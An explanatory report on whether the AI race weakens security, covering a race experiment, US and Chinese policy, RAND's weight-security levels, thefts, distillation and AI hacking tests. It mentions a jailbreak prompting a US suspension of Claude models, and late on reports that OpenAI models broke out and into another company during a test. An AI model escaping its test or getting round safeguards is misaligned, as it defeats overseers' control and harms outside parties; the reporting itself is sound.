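All of these results describe what imaginary developers would do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave. It recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other company.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more each round, with 2.4 units if the opponent chose Safe and 2 if the opponent chose Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, and players who tied split them.

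A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk rose with how often that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, someone who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine faced a 40% risk. A setback did not harm the opponent.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% did not play more safely than those facing 60%, and a person's general willingness to gamble did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. But people in a third group, which the researchers added later with a maximum risk of 10%, seem to have taken more risks than those in the other two.

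The difference between a maximum risk of 60% and one of 90% may have had so little effect partly because the rules made a single Unsafe choice very tempting at either level. Against an opponent who always played Safe, one Unsafe choice in a nine-round game would win the whole prize. Even with a maximum of 90%, that choice carried only a 10% risk, so it was worth about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout and sharing the prize.

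The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied carelessness. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. A race to the bottom would look like this, but the evidence is weaker than that number suggests. In the analysis registered in advance, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others, the effect was less than half as large as in the comparable later analysis and narrowly missed statistical significance.

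The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is even weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often if both players had chosen Safe in the round before. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler version, players who were ahead took slightly more risks, but that result was not significant.

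To explain the copying, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread. When the maximum risk is 10%, players do best by always choosing Unsafe. At 60%, they do best by starting with Unsafe and then copying the opponent. At 90%, they do best by starting with Safe and then copying. Carefulness can therefore survive in a race if carelessness is dangerous enough to the careless player, but only if the opponent is careful too. The model matched the experiment best when it included a lot of random behaviour, so it is one possible explanation of what people did rather than a precise account.

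The experiment's main weakness is that it had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show that competition made anyone less careful. The unsafe option also paid more in every round whatever the opponent did, so some people may have chosen it just for the money. Members of the public playing a short game for small sums may behave differently from a company with lawyers, a board and a reputation to lose.

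### Which assumptions fit security?

All of these models assume that precautions slow development. Some security work does. Microsoft's halt took ten weeks, and strict limits on which employees can use a model's weights would slow researchers down every day. But hiring security staff to work alongside researchers mainly costs money, and replacing an old signing key hardly delays a new product. A race gives a company little reason to neglect measures like these, so if it does, thrift or ordinary error is a more likely explanation.

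The simplest models also assume a single prize. Askell and colleagues doubted this, because companies that enter a market later can learn from the first one's mistakes and often do better. They also pointed out that AI development may have no finish line. Companies would then still hurry to stay in front, but one that lost a few weeks to security work could hope to catch up. Gan's model has a prize, but a lead only raises a lab's chance of winning it. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance, compared with 33% if all three are level.

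The assumption that fits security worst is that a disaster harms all competitors equally. Bova and colleagues note that Armstrong and colleagues gave every team a payoff of zero after a disaster. This makes sense if the disaster kills everyone or leads governments to ban the technology. A break-in is usually different, because it may mainly hurt the careless company or its customers.

In the original example with two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the level of safety depends heavily on who suffers from a failure. Suppose that a failure leaves the winner with nothing but the loser still gets its usual 0.5. The rival now has less to gain by overtaking, because it no longer suffers from the leader's mistakes if it stays behind. With a lead of 0.1, overtaking a leader at safety s is worth just under s − 0.1, which is better than the 0.5 from staying behind only if s is above 0.6. The leader can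 therefore choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.2. If the harm falls entirely on outsiders, neither team has a selfish reason to take any precautions.

| Who suffers from a failure | Leader's precautions, lead of 0.1 | Leader's precautions, lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Only the winner | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Only outsiders | No reason for any | No reason for any |

When a breach hurts mainly the careless company, the race to the bottom should therefore be milder than the original model predicts, though it still happens. Participants in the experiment faced this kind of private risk and still often chose Unsafe.

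When the harm falls on outsiders, competition isn't the main problem. British banks, for example, grew careless because their customers bore the losses from fraud. Making a company pay for the harm would give it a reason to take precautions but would not end the race, because the company would then be in the same position as the winner who alone suffers the harm.

The disasters in these models most resemble containment failures, in which a developer loses control of a powerful AI system and everyone may suffer, including the developer's competitors. Flaws in ordinary AI products are closer to the cases in which the winner or outsiders suffer.

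Theft of model weights doesn't fit any of the three cases well. It reduces the leader's lead when the leader is the victim, and in most of these race models the lead allows a developer to be careful. A company that wants to win therefore has a selfish reason to spend money on security, which the models leave out because none of them includes theft. That reason is strongest when the thief is a direct competitor. If the thief is a foreign government, much of the loss may fall on the company's own country, and the company has no commercial reason to take that loss into account.

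## What have governments done in the name of winning the AI race?

Governments have good reason to make their countries' developers protect their models from foreign spies, and in 2023 the United States took a small step toward this. Since then, American politicians have talked a great deal about beating China. One way to tell whether security suffered is to check whether each measure removed a security precaution, added one, or only changed the language.

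### The reporting rule and its repeal

In the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Joe Biden required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. Until officials chose a better threshold, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers had to report:

- how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers
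- who held the model's weights, and what physical and digital measures protected them
- how the model did in red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its flaws.

A company could have reported poor protection of its weights without breaking the rule. But a company that has to describe its defences to the government has some reason to improve them.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This removed a security precaution, but the race may not have been the reason.

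Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order fits a general dislike of Biden's regulations at least as well as it fits a fear of China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he pointed to R1, a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the repeal, which Trump had promised well before then. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, written before Trump returned to office, mentions the promise. In the same document, Trump also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders, most of which had nothing to do with AI.

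Three days later, Trump issued *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to review everything done under Biden's order, suspend or rescind whatever obstructed the new policy, and write an action plan within 180 days. The order doesn't mention China. It also doesn't name specific precautions to remove, so its effect on security depended on what the officials found.

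### A speech and two new names

At a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Nover (2025), *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). His best-known line was that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times (2025)).

In this speech Vance dismissed safety, but he also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, as The American Bazaar reported. People often cite the speech as proof that the United States gave up on precautions, though the speech itself changed only the administration's language. CyberScoop notes that the administration later arranged voluntary national security tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, without much publicity.

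Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that same month. The institute kept testing models, including one that the US government would suspend in 2026.

The American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The duties the statement lists are milder than this complaint. CAISI would examine foreign systems, write security guidelines, and test models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. It would also defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

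MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. Both could be right, since an agency can change its priorities without dropping its security work. On security, the change was mostly one of language, because CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, as the old institute's were, and the renaming did not end any obligation.

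### The Action Plan and the Pentagon

The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, its demands for speed include removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws, and getting AI into government sooner, especially the military.

The plan also makes several security recommendations. It proposes a centre where operators of critical infrastructure can share information about threats to AI, and high-security data centres for military and intelligence work. It calls for AI that is secure by design, meaning that developers build in protection from the start and switch it on by default. It also recommends that agencies help developers guard against hackers and disloyal staff. These recommendations added no precautions until an agency acted on them, but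 they show that the officials who wanted speed were also worried about theft.

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order on federal pre-emption of state AI laws. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) treats it as part of the same programme. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the order threatened state precautions but did not remove them.

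Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told the armed forces in its January 2026 AI strategy to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. He wanted the armed forces to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He also created a board that can waive internal requirements not set by law. The obstacles he wanted to clear included authorisations to operate, the security approvals a military computer system needs before anyone may use it.

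This strategy comes close to a written decision to drop a safeguard in order to beat a rival, because it permits officials to override a known precaution and gives military competition as the reason. However, it does not show which checks officials have skipped, and some of those checks may have been slow paperwork that protected nobody.

Trump partly balanced this on 5 June 2026 with a memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs agencies to make the best models "broadly available" to their staff, but also to make sure that the systems are reliable and controllable. It also directs defence and intelligence officials to work with companies to secure data centres and advanced AI technology.

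### The review that shrank

By then the administration was worried about models that are good at breaking into computers. On 2 June Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which gave agencies 30 days to begin strengthening their systems and to set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws. Agencies also had until 1 August to design a way for developers to show the government their most capable models before release.

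This is the nearest thing to a replacement for Biden's reporting rule, but the two differ in most respects:

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Strong at hacking, according to a classified test |
| What the government gets | Reports on security and test results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
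| Protection of model weights | Developers must report their measures | No duty to report |

Trump's version is better in two ways. Officials can learn more by testing a model than by reading its developer's account of it, and a model's abilities are a more sensible criterion than the amount of computing that went into it. But developers can decline to take part, and the order rules out compulsory licences. The Congressional Research Service adds that the review may be too short to find the risks, that it is unclear how agencies will pay for some of the new work, and that government files containing sensitive details about AI models may attract attackers.

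A draft of the order from May allowed a longer review than the signed version, up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited AI executives to a signing, then abruptly called it off. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) links the postponement to worries about overregulation.

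If a review delayed a release by its full length, 90 days would use up more than a third of an eight-month lead over China, and 30 days about an eighth. That delay would matter to someone focused on the national race, and even more to a company whose American competitors are only weeks behind, particularly if those competitors can refuse the review. A company can reduce the delay by finishing its own tests during the government's review. On balance the order added a precaution, and pressure from industry probably weakened it.

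### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On the evening of 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the government took the much more forceful step of sending Anthropic an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5, which had recently been released, was the most powerful model Anthropic offered to the public. Mythos 5 had the same underlying abilities but fewer safeguards, and only selected customers could use it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

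According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the method amounted to asking Fable to read some software and fix the flaws, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing before launch had found no jailbreak that worked broadly, but that a perfect defence was probably impossible. It argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

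Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right. In late June officials let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. They lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the return of both models on 1 July.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic offered to let federal authorities test its new models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Those promises may matter more than the suspension. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the government. Meanwhile, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only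 to a small group of approved customers, also at the government's request.

This was a real precaution, since a government that cared only about speed would hardly have switched off one of its country's best models for almost three weeks. But the method was an odd fit for the problem, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The government may also have had other motives. The Pentagon had earlier declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

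Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, said on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reports. The developers had a similar complaint and asked the government for clearer security rules. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a fixed procedure instead of case-by-case decisions.

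### "Whoever wins AI wins"

By September several developers had disclosed that their models had got into systems they should not have reached, and some people in the industry were calling for a slowdown. A reporter asked Trump on 13 September whether AI companies should slow down or face tighter rules. He replied that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives this account, based on a Reuters report. *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (The News International, 2026) quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins".

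Trump also said his solution was to "put guardrails" in place, and he dismissed the warnings of disaster as the work of "very negative forces". His answer neither removed nor added a precaution, but it is good evidence that a president gave rivalry with China as a reason for refusing one. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said much the same that day and added that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who was calling for a slowdown, wanted it to go only as far as the American lead allowed.

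### The China argument as a lobbying tool

Technology companies had been making this argument for years. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have made developers of the largest models test them before release and protect them against unauthorised access, so companies were using the race to oppose a security requirement directly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though his main objection was that it selected models by size and cost without considering how people would use them.

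Meta paid for much of the campaign against regulation. Responsible Statecraft puts Meta's spending on one group, the American Edge Project, at more than $85 million, and describes advertisements that called AI rules "pro-China legislation".

Companies have also pointed to China when asking for money and favours. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When the White House invited comments for its Action Plan, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times, partly to argue for relaxing copyright limits on training data.

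It is hard to know how many people this persuaded. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that officials who favour regulation become keen on helping American companies once he brings up China, but since he is lobbying them, he would probably think it works. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it is an "open secret" that attaching the word "China" to a proposal helps get it through Washington. Both Transformer and Responsible Statecraft are critical of the companies. Transformer also discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic and paid for some of the research centres that shaped Biden's policy.

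### What officials believed anyway

China's government gave American officials reason to worry in 2017, when it published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. People in the defence establishment noticed immediately. In 2021 a federal commission warned that the United States was not prepared and recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. The commission was not fully independent of industry, since its chairman, Eric Schmidt, was the former head of Google.

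The Biden administration's October 2022 restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are better evidence that officials formed their beliefs independently of industry. American chipmakers lost customers because of the restrictions, and Nvidia has called such controls "misguided". Several of the officials behind them came from policy research, and one had studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford. Industry was divided, though, since Anthropic favoured strict controls. Both supporters and opponents of the controls invoked the race with China.

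Trump's administration reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China. Chip controls don't protect a model from theft, but a thief who is short of chips can do less with a stolen model. Hyams (2026), a board member of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails, argues in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* that officials who really feared China would not be arming it. The administration responds that American technology wins when the whole world depends on it.

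Belief in a race is not enough to make governments careless, and in the United States the strongest believers generally took more precautions. Many of Biden's senior advisers believed in a race in the strict sense, in which the first country to reach AGI might gain lasting dominance. Axios reporters found in January 2025 that every background conversation with them came back to China. Yet they made developers report how they protected their models' weights, and they paired leadership with security in the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near, and Trump repealed the reporting requirement.

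The pattern across two administrations, a very small sample, suggests that a government's general view of regulation matters more than how seriously it takes the race. Fear that China will steal a model is a good reason to demand better protection for it, but people who dislike rules can use the same fear to argue against them.

### What China has done

China's main national AI policy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through factories, services and government. Transformer reports that it does not mention AGI. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for AGI. Beijing also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as it would probably have to do for a state-led attempt to build AGI.

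The initiative also supports open-source AI, which in practice includes open-weight models. Publishing weights permanently gives up a security precaution, but the motive seems to be wide adoption rather than haste.

In other respects, China's rules are stricter than American ones. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The United States has no compulsory equivalent. But the Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety. Much of the assessment is about keeping the model from producing forbidden political content, and it does little to prevent theft of the model's weights.

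China's government officially rejects the idea of a race. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded to Amodei's remarks in September by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". This is only rhetoric, and it suits a country that is behind. Around the same time, though, the government published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which adds the loss of human control to its list of risks. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI could threaten Communist Party rule and called for more control over it. Officials have since announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. The framework is a policy document and the law does not exist yet, so neither has added much protection.

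Chinese companies have done more. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 3.6% of them, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. In the following weeks, Tencent published an 81-page report that included outside tests, and DeepSeek hired a third party to examine whether a model could escape human control. Moonshot AI reduced the hacking abilities of its newest model, and Z.ai reviewed the security of its newest model before releasing the weights in stages. Thorbecke, a columnist who had hoped for more from the talks between Trump and Xi Jinping, doubts that the trend will be enough. But these companies added precautions while trying to catch up, whereas a simple model of a race predicts that they would cut corners.

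Thorbecke thinks that self-interest explains much of the change, since a party obsessed with control has little reason to let machines act outside it. American talk about the race may be making the case for safety harder to argue in China. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out in July 2025. One Chinese participant remarked that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

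## Can the leading AI companies keep their models from being stolen?

Neither the US nor the Chinese government makes sure that AI developers can keep spies out, so the companies mostly have to protect their frontier models themselves. A rival might want a model's weights, the methods used to train it, or its behaviour, which distillation can partly copy.

The weights are probably the most valuable of these, and in some ways the easiest to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explains that a company has a good chance of noticing someone copying the weights because the file is so large, and that most people who use a model never need to read the whole file. But to run the model, a thief who gets the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), and it may be possible to work out the architecture from the weights.

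Training methods are harder to contain than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that someone can give part of it away in a brief conversation. A researcher who changes jobs will still remember what worked. The methods may also stay useful for longer than the weights, because they help build the next model.

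A rival can distill a model without breaking in, by signing up as a customer and training its own model on the answers. The developer sells those answers, so it can't withhold them.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and estimated which attackers could use each. It then set out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each including all the measures of the levels below it.

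| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who pick targets at random | Two-step logins, records of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
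| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their ordinary operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | A completely isolated network |

RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, so that one mistake doesn't expose everything. It recommends two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

Limiting how fast data can leave a server works because a model's weights are much larger than any output it produces. If a server can send out only one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file takes nearly 12 days to leave, which gives the company time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought it would badly hamper legitimate users without stopping thieves.

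The step from SL3 to SL4 is large. Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered them. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. However well a company guards one copy of its weights, a thief can steal a second copy left on a less secure machine.

### What the top level would demand

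At SL5, the weights would stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when the model was serving customers. Everyone with access would work under supervision, and even people with permission could not take much data out of the room. The company would have to make its own software and hardware or get them from an extremely reliable source. Engineers could not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to find the cause of a serious fault in the service. Microsoft, by contrast, put uptime ahead of security in 2021, when it stopped replacing its signing keys after an outage.

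The exception for serving customers is the hard part. An AI company earns its money by having the model answer questions over the internet, and in 2024 no equipment existed for doing this at SL5. RAND concluded that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible", that some of the work might take years, and that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies.

Later writers have been no more optimistic. *Implications of the AI security gap* guesses that a list of all the software researchers use at a frontier developer would be longer than the article itself, and all of that software would need to come from trustworthy sources. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers data centres that aim for this level, came out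 only in May 2026.

The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop anybody. Others believed that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major power. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. The top two levels are therefore informed guesses, and a company that met the SL5 requirements might still have its model stolen.

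### Where the companies stand

Companies seldom say which of RAND's security levels they have reached. *AI companies are not on track* puts most of them at SL2 or SL3, but that estimate was made from outside the companies and is now old.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. They did not cover the most sophisticated state attackers or employees who could get access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so Anthropic promised less than SL3 on that point. Leaving out employees matters for outside attackers too, because a hacker who takes over an employee's computer has that employee's access. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it repeated RAND's view that SL5 was not yet possible.

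Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's scale to recommend security levels that rise with a model's abilities, up to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations are for the whole industry, though, and the framework warns that one company's precautions do much less good if others don't take them.

Critics think the companies are moving too slowly. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes American frontier research as vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, above all by China. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that security has not kept up with what the models can do. Neither claim is a measurement, but both are consistent with what the companies admit. No company mentioned here claims to be safe from a determined major power, and according to RAND, none could have been safe from one in 2024.

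### What thieves have taken so far

RAND knew of at least one leading model whose weights had leaked permanently, Meta's in March 2023, and perhaps a second, from the French company Mistral in January 2024. In both cases the developer had given people access and someone passed the model on. That may be why Bengio and colleagues could still report no confirmed theft of weights at the end of 2025.

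In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details of the company's technology from the discussions. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

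Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI after the intrusion, sent the board a memo saying the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He later complained in the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness* that AI companies compared their security with that of "random tech startups". OpenAI rejected his description of its security.

The clearest case of espionage involved a trusted employee. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files between May 2022 and April 2023 while secretly building an AI business in China. The files described the chips and software of the data centres where Google trains its models. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He took know-how rather than weights,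 and he already had permission to see much of it. SL3 is supposed to make this sort of theft difficult, and there is no sign that Google skipped a precaution because it was in a hurry.

The largest known campaigns copied only the models' behaviour. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with some 13 million of the exchanges coming from MiniMax. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary business customer could easily reach, so a limit on each account would not have helped much. Anthropic said MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

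Anthropic competes with these companies and favours strict controls on selling chips to China, so it had reasons to make the campaigns sound alarming. It also cannot see how much the campaigns improved its rivals' models. Even so, rivalry gave the companies a clear motive, and the protections in RAND's scale that guard the weights file would not have stopped the campaigns.

On 25 July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security company, got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. Their account, *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), says this gave them access to OpenAI's internal code. They proved it by submitting a harmless proposed change, without reading anything sensitive, and reported the problem. OpenAI fixed its side about 14 hours after the first report and later paid them $6,500. The whole effort took less than 72 hours from the first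 discovery. *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (CBS News, 2026) notes that Claude is a competitor's AI.

Hacktron's researchers reached code but did not claim to have taken any weights, so OpenAI may have protected its weights much better than it protected its employees' accounts. But source code contains training methods, and a foreign intelligence service would have kept going instead of reporting the flaws. The flaws look like ordinary errors, one in other people's software and one in how OpenAI had set up its own systems. By November OpenAI had engaged Hacktron to test its connections to outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

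AI companies can also leak information by accident. Fortune reported in March 2026 that Anthropic had left details of an unreleased model in an unsecured data store. A week later Mercor, a startup that works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed a major breach. Carelessness and breaches at suppliers seem to explain more of the publicly known incidents than haste does, but those incidents are a poor sample. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

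### Attacks are getting cheaper

Poor security is becoming more costly because AI models can now do much of an attacker's work. On 1 December 2026 the British government's testing body published AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), about two OpenAI models and a simulated company network. The institute had spent five months building the network, with help from a security firm, and had not planted any way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

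| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Its chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the new test to last "a lot longer".

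Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses the limits of the test. Nobody was watching the network and trying to remove the intruder, as a good security team would. A setup error gave the models a head start. The institute also switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse such work, so the result doesn't mean any customer can break into a company for $168.

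The absence of safeguards in the model the institute tested is less reassuring where theft is concerned, because a thief who stripped the safeguards from stolen weights would have roughly the same model. A stolen frontier model is therefore also a tool for further thefts. The attacker need not be a person, since *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own models broke into another company during a test in July.

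A second evaluator, Irregular, tested the model on real software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. This suggests that AI is making ordinary attackers more capable faster than it is replacing the best human teams. Attackers who used to be a level below a company's SL2 or SL3 defences on RAND's scale may no longer be.

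AI models are also getting better at hacking quickly. The AI Security Institute measures hacking tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and tracks the longest tasks that models complete four times out of five. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and two newer models have since exceeded that trend. At that rate, the length grows nearly sixfold in a year. A company whose security programme takes two years has to design it for much stronger attackers than it faces at the start.

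Defenders can use the same tools. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman argues that companies that act quickly could make the internet more secure than it has ever been. Brockman is the president of OpenAI, which sells such tools, but Anderson's arithmetic supports the idea that cheap enough testing eventually favours the defender. Before then it favours the attacker, and a company can't recover weights stolen during that period.

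### What is protection worth?

A simple calculation shows when it pays to delay development for the sake of security. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of its rival, and there is a 50% chance that the rival will steal its model. A theft would cut the lead to one month. On average, the lead is worth

0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 1 = 6.5 months.

Now suppose the developer stops for two months to improve its security, which cuts the chance of theft to 10%. Its lead falls to ten months, but it is much more likely to keep it:

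0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 months.

The two-month pause gains the developer a net 2.6 months. The developer could pause for almost five months before it did worse than with no pause.

The numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on some of them:

| Change to the example | Average lead without the pause | With the pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 9.1 months |
| The lead is 8 months | 4.5 | 5.5 |
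| The lead is 4 months | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| A theft leaves 6 months of the lead | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| The chance of theft starts at 20% | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| The pause cuts the chance only to 40% | 6.5 | 6.4 |

The weakest assumption is the twelve-month lead, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead over China. On hacking tests, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. With the other numbers unchanged, the pause is worthwhile only if the lead is longer than five and a half months.

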